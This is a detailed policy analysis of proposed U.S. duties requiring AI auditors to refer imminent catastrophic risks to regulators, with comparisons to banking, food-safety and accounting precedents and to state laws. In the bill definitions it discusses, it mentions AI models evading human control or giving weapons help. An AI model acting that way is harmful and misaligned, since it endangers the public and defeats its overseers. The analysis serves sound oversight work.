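# Mandatory referral duties for auditors who find imminent catastrophic risk: the AI proposals and the precedents in other safety regimes

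## What a mandatory referral duty is and why regulators impose one

A mandatory referral duty legally requires a private auditor to tell a public authority about a serious hazard at the firm under audit, even if the auditor's contract requires confidentiality. An auditor here is any outside person or body that examines a firm against a standard, usually for a fee the firm pays. This includes crane inspectors, food-safety certifiers and AI evaluators as well as accountants. Versions of the duty already exist in banking, food safety and other fields, and two American proposals from 2026 would extend it to the auditors of the largest AI developers.

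Suppose such an auditor, working inside an AI company, concludes from her tests that a model the company already uses may soon help somebody kill people on a large scale. Her firm has signed a confidentiality agreement, and its next report to the government is due in five months. She tells the managers, who read the tests differently and want to carry on. She can keep arguing or resign. If she calls a government office instead, she breaks the agreement, and her firm probably loses the client.

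A referral duty requires an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk to report it. The duty need not require her to look for hazards outside her normal work, and it gives her no power over the model. In 1994, British ministers required the auditors of banks and other financial firms to report what they came across, but declined to make them seek out fraud. The government's reason was that this would stray too far from auditors' traditional role, according to Hansard (1994), the record of Parliament's debates.

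### How the duty differs from its neighbours

Safety laws often require the firm itself to report accidents. The FRONTIER Act (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give an AI developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the 72 hours start only when the developer has grounds to believe that an incident has occurred. The managers in the example see no incident, so they have nothing to report. A referral duty gives the authority a second assessment of the same evidence, from an auditor whose interests differ from the firm's.

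Accountants have permission to disclose, which is weaker than a duty. Since 2017, the profession's worldwide code of ethics, written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), has let an auditor tell an appropriate authority about a client's lawbreaking if it threatens substantial harm to investors, employees or the public. IFAC's *Post-Implementation Review* (2026), a presentation from the International Federation of Accountants, still describes disclosure as permitted. The auditor must respond to the problem, starting with the client's managers, but may decide not to tell the authority. IESBA's *Responding to Non-Compliance with Laws and Regulations* (2015), the draft that set out the rule, warned that the code cannot override national secrecy laws and that an accounting firm might have no protection if the client sued it for breach of confidentiality.

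Whistleblower laws protect people who choose to speak up, but they don't require anyone to do so. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, includes this kind of protection. According to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the bill would bar retaliation against employees and independent contractors who provide information about AI violations.

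Publishing an audit report serves a different audience from a referral and takes longer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 30 days after receiving an assessment to post a summary and a redacted copy online, and the redactions could cover trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. For a finding like the one in the example, the public copy would probably omit the passages an official would need in order to act. A referral can include them because it goes to one office in confidence.

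### The eight elements of a referral duty

Referral duties vary a good deal from one field to the next, and eight choices account for most of the variation.

| Element | What the rule settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which findings set off the duty | A model that may cause mass deaths counts; a late filing presumably does not |
| Degree of certainty | Whether suspicion is enough, or reasonable belief, or a settled conclusion | Whether Monday's tests suffice or she must repeat them |
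| Recipient | Which regulator, minister, prosecutor or police force must hear | Whose number she rings |
| Time limit | How long the auditor has, and from what moment | Whether the clock starts with the tests or with her conclusion |
| Client-first reporting | Whether the auditor must tell the client, and perhaps wait, before telling the authority | Whether the managers get a chance to repair the model, or to bury the finding |
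| Legal protection | Whether a report in good faith shields the auditor from suit or dismissal | Whether the company can sue over the confidentiality agreement |
| Penalty for silence | What an auditor risks by not reporting | A fine, the loss of a licence, or nothing |
| Power on receipt | What the authority can do with the report | Whether anybody can halt the model that week |

Some triggers are hard to word in a way that an auditor can use. IESBA tried three versions. The test in its 2012 draft was whether disclosure was in the public interest, which many respondents found too broad and vague. The board then tried the "gravity of the matter", which participants at its 2014 meetings also found unclear. It settled on "substantial harm", adapted from an American securities rule that lets lawyers reveal a client's violation to prevent "substantial injury" to investors.

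Respondents also pointed out that it may be unclear who should receive the report, because a country may have competent authorities at federal, state and city level, or none at all. The board answered that an appropriate authority is one that can receive the information and have it investigated and acted on, but it left auditors to work out which body that was. Auditors don't need to do this research if a statute names a single office, which matters more when they have only a few days to report.

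The elements also affect one another. If the penalty for silence is heavy and the required degree of certainty is low, an auditor has reason to report almost anything. If the duty applies only once the auditor has reached a settled conclusion, the auditor has reason to avoid reaching one. Reporting to the client first uses up part of the time limit. And a report does little good if the office that receives it can only file it, even if the other elements are well designed.

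### The argument for a duty over a permission

The argument has four premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

American agencies already rely on private examiners to check imported food, children's products, medical devices and much else. *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, gives the main reason: the number of firms and products to check keeps growing and agency resources do not. But when a private auditor finds a hazard, only the auditor and the client know about it unless a rule requires the information to be passed on. ACUS warned that the private standards agencies borrow for these programmes may contain confidentiality provisions, and that an agency may need its own reporting rules to get the information.

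The gap is probably wider in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, points out that such audits can require sustained access to non-public details of models and to internal processes, and that most governments struggle to build and keep the expertise for them. It also says that evaluators work under confidential contracts whose terms regulators rarely see. The FRONTIER Act would build on this division of labour. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the bill would have the Commerce Department set the criteria for licensing auditors and intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk (roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident). The department would therefore need someone to tell it when such a risk arises.

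The premise has limits. British and American government institutes test some models before release, so the state has some information of its own. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access of an ordinary user. A referral duty on auditors with so little access would produce very little, so the argument assumes they have more.

The next premise is that the client pays the auditor and can replace her. The best evidence that this distorts reports is a two-year field experiment on environmental audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012). Plants in the control group chose and paid their own auditors, as was usual. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool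 and had other people re-check a random share of their reports. The researchers found that auditors under the usual system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new arrangement, auditors reported more truthfully, far fewer plants were falsely passed as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so its results do not isolate the effect of the fee. They also concern routine readings, and an auditor who would misreport an emissions figure might still speak up about a danger to thousands of lives. A bigger problem for the argument is that the experiment supports a different remedy, because it took the choice of auditor away from the plant rather than adding a duty to refer. Lord Eatwell proposed something similar in the 1994 Lords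 debate. He wanted an independent body to appoint the auditors of financial firms, so that they did not depend for future work on the directors whose accounts they examined. The minister replied that the appointment was a matter for shareholders. A referral duty is a milder reform, which leaves the fee arrangement unchanged but makes it unlawful for an auditor to stay silent about an imminent catastrophic risk.

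The case for a duty rather than a permission depends mainly on competition between auditors. If the law only permits reporting, each report is the auditor's own decision, and the client can hold it against her and move to a rival known for discretion. Each auditor might be willing to report if all the others did, but stay silent for fear that they won't. A duty on every auditor in the market weakens this fear, because the client can no longer switch to a firm that may lawfully stay silent. It also lets the auditor tell the client that the law left her no choice.

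Some evidence suggests that auditors gain little by speaking up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined all the reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection did not rely on auditors, investors or the securities regulator. Employees, the media and industry regulators mattered more than theory would suggest. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010), concluded that auditors "do not seem to gain much" from whistleblowing. But the paper attributes the pattern partly to differences in access to information, so weak incentives are not the whole explanation. There is a more direct sign of the problem from IFAC, whose reasons for the accountants' rule include auditors who simply resigned when they found lawbreaking at a client, which protected them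 but left the authority uninformed.

British history supports this premise less than one might expect. Before 1994, bank auditors had a right to report to the Bank of England. Parliament made this a duty after the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), a vast fraud that came to light in 1991. *Turning auditors into policemen* (Trapp, 1993) reports that Lord Justice Bingham, who led the inquiry, found no sign that any formal barrier between auditors and the Bank had influenced events. A parliamentary committee thought the permission had "worked well" but still wanted a duty, so that auditor, client and regulator would have no doubt about their positions. The case for the change was therefore clarity, and nobody had shown that the permission had failed at BCCI.

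Legal protection strengthens the case for putting the duty in statute. The reasoning comes from IESBA, which proposed requiring disclosure in 2012 but dropped the idea three years later. Its legal advice was that protection for people who report generally comes with a specific legal obligation to do so, which an ethics code cannot create. Several countries also give the code legal force, and in extreme cases a person convicted on the strength of a report might face execution. The board thought that only lawmakers should decide whether to accept such consequences. These are good reasons for a professional body not to impose a duty worldwide, but they apply much less to a legislature, which can put the duty, the recipient of reports and the legal protection in one act.

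The last premise is that the ordinary reporting cycle is too slow, since the next report may be five months away. The accountants' code normally requires an auditor to understand the matter, raise it with management and judge the response before reporting it outside the organisation. IESBA's *Responding to Non-Compliance with Laws and Regulations* (2016), which explains the final rule, added an exception for an imminent breach of law that would cause substantial harm. The auditor may then go straight to an authority, after considering whether to talk to management first. The premise is weaker where the law already requires fast reporting. The FRONTIER Act would require an assessment report at least every six months, but also a supplementary one within seven days once an auditor determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, so a separate referral under that bill would save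 days rather than months.

Speed also explains why the AI proposals require referral only for imminent catastrophic risk: the regular report arrives soon enough for everything else. The points about access, fees and lost business would, on their own, support mandatory referral of every serious violation. Under the Great American AI Act draft, DLA Piper reports, auditors would have to refer matters involving imminent catastrophic risk but could choose whether to refer ordinary violations.

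Opponents of such duties make three main objections. The first is that clients may hide things from an auditor who has to report them, although IESBA, defending its code's permission to report against the same complaint, thought that managers with something to hide would hide it whatever the code said. The second is that auditors may report weak suspicions to protect themselves. Accountants already had this worry in 1993, and the later history of suspicious activity reports in banking is a test of it. The third is that a rule may replace judgement. One prominent auditor told Trapp that auditors without a duty could often spend two or three days persuading directors to act, and then bring the regulator a solution along with the problem.

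## The referral clause in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would make referral mandatory, but it leaves much to the auditor's judgement, including the decision that starts the referral deadline. The duty falls on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the Commerce Department would license to assess how the largest AI developers manage catastrophic risk. Section 5(p)(1)(B) applies when an IVO, in the course of its work under section 5, "determines" that a developer's model fails to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". The IVO must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and no later than 72 hours after its determination, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order against the model. The closest parallel in existing American law is the rule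 that requires certain food-safety auditors to notify the Food and Drug Administration of serious hazards.

### From the June draft to the July bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Most of its 269 pages covered other subjects, such as job losses, cybersecurity and research funding. Section 112 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) required an IVO to make a referral if it determined that a developer's "failure to comply with this section" posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO had seven days to refer the matter "for enforcement" to the Attorney General and to any state attorney general who had opted in.

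This trigger would have missed the most worrying cases. Section 112 required developers to hire an IVO, give it access, respond to its reports and keep records, but it did not require their models to meet any safety standard. A developer could have complied fully while running a model that its auditor thought likely to kill people, and the auditor would have had no breach of that section to refer. The clause also did not cover section 111, which a developer would have broken by ignoring its own published safety plan.

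Under the FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced on 23 July, referral depends on the condition of the model and no longer requires a breach. This explains why the referral now goes to the Secretary of Commerce instead of the Attorney General. The bill, like the June draft, contains no rule that a model must achieve acceptable levels of mitigation, so an Attorney General who received a referral about a dangerous model might find no violation to take to court. Even with a violation, the draft offered only civil penalties of up to $1 million a day and an injunction to comply with the section. Section 8 of the new bill lets the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if there has been no violation.

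In return, the sponsors gave up some of the shared enforcement that the Office of Lori Trahan had praised in a *Frequently Asked Questions* sheet on the June draft as a way to ensure that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". Section 8 gives the emergency power to one official, and no other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. States that opt in would still receive referrals, but their attorneys general could sue only over breaches of the bill's reporting and audit rules.

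The table sets the two versions side by side, using the eight elements of a referral duty and adding the developers each one covers.

| Element | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A breach of the audit section that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A model with inadequate mitigation that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Degree of certainty | The IVO "determines" | The IVO "determines" |
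| Recipient | U.S. Attorney General and opted-in state attorneys general | Secretary of Commerce; opted-in state attorneys general also receive referrals |
| Time limit | Seven days | As soon as practicable, 72 hours at most |
| Client-first reporting | None | None |
| Legal protection | Immunity from claims over a catastrophe; job protection for whistleblowers | Immunity from claims over a catastrophe |
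| Penalty for silence | Loss of licence | Loss of licence |
| Power on receipt | Lawsuit for penalties and compliance | Emergency order against the model |
| Developers covered | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |

The June section would also have expired three years after enactment. The July bill has no expiry date.

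### What the auditor must conclude

The 72 hours start when the IVO makes its own determination, but the bill does not define that word or specify how much evidence a determination requires. Developers face a stricter test because their 72-hour limit for reporting incidents depends on what they know, and an investigator could later use emails to show that a company knew enough on a given day. An auditor with equally alarming facts who wants to repeat the tests has not yet made a determination. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether three weeks of re-testing was careful work or stalling. Under the bill, the Commerce Department must set minimum requirements for assessments by regulation. These might include a deadline for reaching a view on an alarming result, which could narrow the gap.

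The duty belongs to the organization, and the bill does not specify who within it must reach the conclusion that triggers referral, although a lead partner must sign each assessment report. If the evaluator who ran the tests is sure on Monday and the partner agrees on Thursday, the referral period probably starts on Thursday, and it may never start if the partner never agrees.

An IVO may subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist, such as a laboratory that tests whether a model can help make a pathogen. For that work, the subcontractor "shall stand in the place of" the IVO and takes on every obligation in section 5. A subcontractor that reaches its own determination would therefore have to make its own referral, apparently even if the IVO disagreed.

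The phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" sets a cost-benefit test. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose an auditor expects a model to bring $5 billion in benefits over the next year, and thinks it might help cause a disaster costing $50 billion. If she multiplies the loss by its probability, the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of disaster is below 10%. At 5%, the expected loss is $2.5 billion, so she would have no duty to refer the risk.

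The bill does not prescribe this multiplication, and an auditor could reasonably give mass death more weight than the arithmetic implies. But on any reading she has to estimate the model's benefits, which tests for dangerous capabilities don't measure. The more useful a model is, the more danger it can pose before the duty applies.

Section 8 lets the Secretary halt a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever its benefits, so the Secretary could lawfully halt a model that the auditor had no duty to refer. The auditor could still raise the risk in an ordinary assessment report. The IVO decides how often to file these reports, subject to the six-month minimum, and could send one early to the Under Secretary for AI Security, the new Commerce official who would run the system.

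"Imminent catastrophic risk" is the hardest phrase to interpret. The June draft left it undefined. The FRONTIER Act defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but "present or impending" then describes the risk rather than the disaster. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or use of it, will materially contribute to a disaster above a set threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. The disaster must also result from the model giving someone non-public help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

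If one definition is substituted into the other, the auditor has to look for a present or impending risk of such a disaster, so "present" describes the risk rather than the harm. A model with a material chance of helping with an attack three years from now therefore poses a present risk today. On this reading "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the duty covers nearly every model with inadequate mitigation. Courts usually avoid readings that leave a word without meaning, and the emergency powers in section 8 suggest that the drafters had near-term harm in mind. But an auditor with 72 hours cannot wait for a court to decide. She has reason to read the phrase broadly if she fears for her licence, or narrowly if she fears for her relationship with the client. Congress could settle the question by applying "imminent" to the harm, for instance by asking whether a disaster is likely within a stated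 number of weeks.

### A referral from test result to emergency order

Suppose that the bill has become law and the auditor from the opening example works for a licensed IVO. In early March 2029 her firm reported that the developer's mitigation was acceptable. On Monday 2 April she finds that a model already in use gives more detailed help with a pathogen than any public source does. Her colleagues repeat the tests, and at 10 a.m. on Thursday 5 April the lead partner concludes that the March finding no longer holds and that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The table assumes that the Secretary acts quickly and that the developer contests the order.

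| Date in 2029 | Step | Rule in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 5 April, 10 a.m. | The IVO makes its determination | Both of the IVO's time limits start |
| Sunday 8 April, 10 a.m. | Latest time for the referral to the Secretary | 72 hours after the determination |
| Tuesday 10 April | The Secretary serves a provisional order | No deadline |
| Thursday 12 April | Latest date for a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer | Seven days after the determination |
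| Friday 13 April | Latest date for the Secretary to notify Congress | Three days after the order |
| Friday 20 April | Latest date for the developer to request a hearing | 10 days after service |
| Sunday 20 May | Latest date for the Secretary's decision after the hearing | 30 days after the request |
| Monday 21 May | The Secretary issues a final order | Before the provisional order lapses on 25 May |
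| Sunday 19 August | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | 90 days after issue |

The bill does not list what a referral must contain, so the message of 8 April could be short. The supplemental report must describe the new information, assess whether it threatens an imminent catastrophic risk and recommend corrective actions. If the developer receives the report on 12 April, it has seven days to reply with its plans, and the IVO then has seven more to judge whether they are adequate. The developer must send the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion by 3 May.

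In this example, the referral reaches the government four days before the supplemental report is due. The difference is larger when a model is new, because supplemental reports correct something in an earlier report, such as a favourable finding. An IVO that has never reported on a developer has nothing to correct, so the referral is the only fast report the bill requires of it.

The auditor need not warn the developer before making the referral, but the developer will usually learn of the problem soon, because the supplemental report goes to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The Secretary must also give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a hearing before issuing a provisional order, unless the risk is too imminent to allow these steps. If the Secretary skips them, the Secretary must explain why in writing.

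A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination by the Secretary. It lasts at most 45 days, and it can end sooner if the Secretary decides the hearing early and issues no final order within the following week. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary appoints, conducts the hearing, and the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding that states its factual basis. Before making the finding, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, whose agreement is not required, and the department must apply any relevant testing methods it has published. Each renewal lasts up to 90 more days and requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

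Courts can hear only constitutional challenges until there is a final order. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which may set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Suing does not automatically suspend the order. In the example, a single final finding could keep the model off for 131 days, from 10 April to 19 August.

An order can forbid certain uses, exclude certain users or require particular safeguards without shutting the model down completely. In this case the Secretary might let the company keep selling the model once it blocks requests about pathogens. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on the model's outputs. A company that violates an order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully faces up to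 ten years in prison.

The Secretary decides whether to act on a referral. The referral is "for consideration of an emergency order", and under section 8 the Secretary "may" issue one. Section 8's deadlines for telling Congress, deciding the hearing and answering a request to lift the order apply only after the Secretary issues one. The Secretary has no deadline for answering a referral and need not explain a refusal to the auditor or anyone else.

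### Auditors outside the duty

The most surprising omission is the annual compliance auditor. Section 4(c) requires every large developer, meaning one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, to hire an outside auditor each year to check compliance with its published safety framework. The auditor gets timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the job, and so could easily come across the same test results as an IVO. But the auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the government. The bill gives the auditor no duty to refer a danger and no express permission to do so, and it allows the developer to impose confidentiality requirements. At the very largest companies, the auditor would work alongside an IVO, which does have a duty to refer.

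Smaller developers do not need an IVO. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a Canary Institute commentary published soon after the bill was introduced, estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. It points out that the Secretary's emergency power covers every frontier developer, but the only mandatory route to it starts with the auditors of those five. The threshold also excludes some rich companies, because a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A company that spent $20 billion on training but sold almost nothing would not need an IVO, however capable its models were.

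The duty also would not begin at once, because a very large developer has a year to hire an IVO after the department first licenses one with capacity to take on the work. The department must write its licensing rules within 180 days of enactment, but it has no deadline for granting the first licence.

### Protection for speaking and penalties for silence

The bill protects auditors mainly from liability for missing a danger. Under section 5(q), a licensed IVO is immune from claims for loss "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The drafters copied this standard from the law that shields makers of vaccines and other pandemic products, and their June draft still contained that law's term "covered countermeasure".

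Suppose an IVO's referral leads the Secretary to suspend a model for six weeks, and further tests show that the IVO was wrong. No catastrophe has happened, so the developer's lost revenue does not obviously result from one, and the developer might sue for negligence or breach of contract. The IVO would answer that the law compelled the referral. A court would probably accept this, since the duty depends on what the IVO determined and not on whether it was right. But the developer could still challenge the tests behind the determination, and a small auditing firm might struggle to pay for its defence against one of the world's largest companies. Express protection from liability for referrals made in good faith would remove most of this risk.

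Confidentiality is a smaller gap. The developer may impose confidentiality requirements on an IVO if they are reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and business information. No clause states that the referral duty overrides these requirements, but a contract term that forbade a mandatory referral is unlikely to count as reasonable, and courts do not normally enforce promises to break the law. The requirements are a greater problem when an auditor only suspects a danger and wants to ask a government specialist whether a result is as bad as it looks. The referral duty does not yet apply at that stage, so she cannot rely on it to override the contract.

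The civil penalties in section 5 apply to developers. The only penalty the bill lists for an IVO is loss of its licence, which the Under Secretary must revoke on finding that the IVO has failed to comply with its obligations. This is a severe penalty for a firm whose whole business is auditing AI developers, and it is the same whether a referral is a day late or never made. An Under Secretary who needs the few licensed firms to stay in business may hesitate to make the finding.

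Another ground for revocation could discourage referrals. An IVO must lose its licence if models it has verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation, unless it shows that it identified the failure in an assessment or supplemental report, that it recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure is due to the developer not making them. A referral does not count as such a report. In the example, the firm approved the developer's mitigation in March and found it inadequate in April, before it had recommended any corrections. Read strictly, the exception would not protect the firm, and its own referral would be the best evidence against it. The wording therefore gives an IVO a reason to avoid determining that its last report was wrong, although a sensible Under Secretary would presumably not punish an auditor for a danger that only new tests could reveal.

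The individual evaluator has even less protection than her firm. The FRONTIER Act leaves out the June draft's whistleblower protection, which employees and contractors could not have signed away. The Canary Institute's commentary calls the omission odd, because the bill sets up a channel through which any member of the public can confidentially report a critical safety incident. An employee could use the channel, but the bill would not protect her if her employer then fired her. An evaluator whose partner refuses to make a determination has only that channel left, and it is meant for incidents that have already occurred.

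The Commerce Department would need specialists to read a referral and judge a disputed result within days. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department body that was to run the system, against a current budget of $15 million. According to the Canary Institute's commentary, the July bill appropriates nothing, so the department would have to find the money elsewhere. The bill also leaves the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, a fixed term or subpoena power. The lack of subpoena power matters less for the very large developers, since the Under Secretary can demand the full assessment report with its supporting materials and can order a fresh assessment to check a finding.

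### Reactions and present status

The sponsors' published explanations of the June draft barely mentioned mandatory referral. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office said only that IVOs "may refer violations" to the authorities. Her office argued for private verifiers on the grounds that they are more agile than a federal regulator and can draw on the same innovative capacities as the AI companies. According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks prompted Trahan's interest in the legislation. The July bill reflects this concern by adding cyber weapons to the definition of catastrophic risk, which in June had named only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

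Most objections to the June draft concerned its scope and its limits on state AI laws. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that a House Democratic commission on AI found the draft inadequate. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

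The sponsors responded by taking the frontier provisions out and introducing them separately seven weeks later, in a month when a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was in the news. Obernolte presented the narrow coverage as a strength, saying in a statement reproduced in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the bill focuses oversight on "the largest developers and most advanced models". That is a fair reason to spare small companies the cost of an IVO, but it does not explain why the compliance auditors that other large developers must hire anyway should have no duty to report an imminent catastrophe.

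The bill, H.R. 9925, has six sponsors from both parties but has made little visible progress. In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, with a further referral to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. If the bill does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

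## What AI auditors may and must report today

While the FRONTIER Act is in committee, no state AI law requires the auditor in the opening example to tell a government office what she has found. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on catastrophic AI risk. All three put the duty to report on the developer, and only Illinois requires an outside audit. An auditor's contract largely determines what she may tell officials. The table covers enacted laws and AI companies' voluntary arrangements.

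| Arrangement | Must the auditor tell the government? | What may she do? | Who can redact or delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | No | Report to the developer; anything further depends on her contract | The developer redacts the copy that officials receive |
| California SB 53 (in force) and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, and neither requires an audit | Depends on her contract | The developer writes the reports |
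| California SB 813 (rules due by 2028) | No | Depends on her contract | No rule for findings about clients |
| California AB 1405 (registry from 2029) | No | Report to the client; anything further depends on her contract | No rule |
| METR staff at Anthropic | No | Publish | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No | Publish, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
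| Auditors promised to the White House | Not among the dated commitments | Not among the dated commitments | Not among the dated commitments |

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and made the other disclosures required by the same section of the act. She need not run her own tests, but she will probably see the results of the developer's tests, because the framework must explain how the developer looks for dangerous capabilities.

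The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. It may also require the auditor to work on its premises, forbid copying documents or taking notes, and impose confidentiality, as long as the restrictions protect interests such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The act makes no exception for an imminent danger.

The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departures from the rules. It need not give an opinion on whether a model is dangerous, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If those officials ask for the report, the developer may still redact it. Public safety is one of the permitted grounds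 for redaction, so a developer could remove the details of a pathogen test from the copy that goes to the emergency agency. The act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if officials have them, but it creates no procedure for sending them to officials.

The act's faster deadlines apply to the developer. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York uses the same deadlines, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), while California allows 15 days for an ordinary incident and 24 hours for one that threatens life. In Illinois and California,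 the 24-hour rule covers only incidents that have already happened. A test showing that a model could help with a pathogen is not an incident under either act, even if the danger is urgent.

An auditor can still use these rules to put pressure on the developer. If she finds evidence that an incident has occurred and sends it to the managers in writing, they may then know enough for the 72-hour reporting period to begin. A developer that then fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. Her letter also makes it harder for the developer to defend a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, because the act excuses such statements only if they were reasonable and made in good faith.

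She could also report a critical safety incident through the channel open to the public. But the act does not release her from her contract if she does, and officials may ignore public reports, though they must review those from developers.

### California's registry and its voluntary verifiers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) created the incident-reporting system that Illinois largely copied. The bill requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but does not require them to hire any. In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors, neither of which requires an auditor to report a hazard. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom linked the laws to concerns raised by recent AI incidents.

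SB 813 and the federal proposals both use the term "independent verification organization", but for different arrangements. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers may choose whether to hire a designated organization. Each organization must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, funding and governance. It can meet this requirement without disclosing that a client's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

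The agency might be able to add a referral duty without new legislation. The statute sets only minimum criteria for designation, and the agency can withdraw a designation from an organization that fails to follow "appropriate standards". A standard on reporting imminent dangers would arguably fit within that power. It would bind only organizations that sought designation, so a developer could avoid it by hiring an auditor without one.

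AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's controls for compliance with California law must first register with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor must give the client a report on the results, any deficiencies and possible remedies, and must keep the supporting documents for ten years. The law doesn't require the auditor to send the report to the state.

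An earlier version of the law would have restricted auditors more. The March 2026 text in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) banned auditors from disclosing a client's confidential information without written consent, apart from a closed list of exceptions. Auditors could have answered a subpoena or an official inquiry, defended themselves in a lawsuit or consulted another auditor. They could not have alerted an official to an imminent danger on their own initiative unless another law specifically permitted it. The legislature removed the ban, but the enacted law does not override a contract that forbids disclosure.

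### Whistleblower protection for employees and outsiders

The California and Illinois acts protect a "covered employee" who reports a danger. Both define this as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and neither definition explicitly requires the employer to be the developer. The acts also prohibit developers from enforcing a contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. An evaluator employed by an audit firm could therefore argue that she is covered and that the developer cannot use the confidentiality agreement to stop her from making such a report.

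A court would probably reject the argument. Both acts require the developer to tell covered employees about their rights, for instance by posting a notice in its workplaces, and to give them an anonymous internal channel. These rules make sense mainly for the developer's own staff. AB 1405 also expressly protects auditors' employees, but only when they report that the auditor has broken that law. This suggests that California's legislature names auditors' staff when it means to protect them. Even if a court accepted the argument, it would not help the audit firm or a self-employed evaluator.

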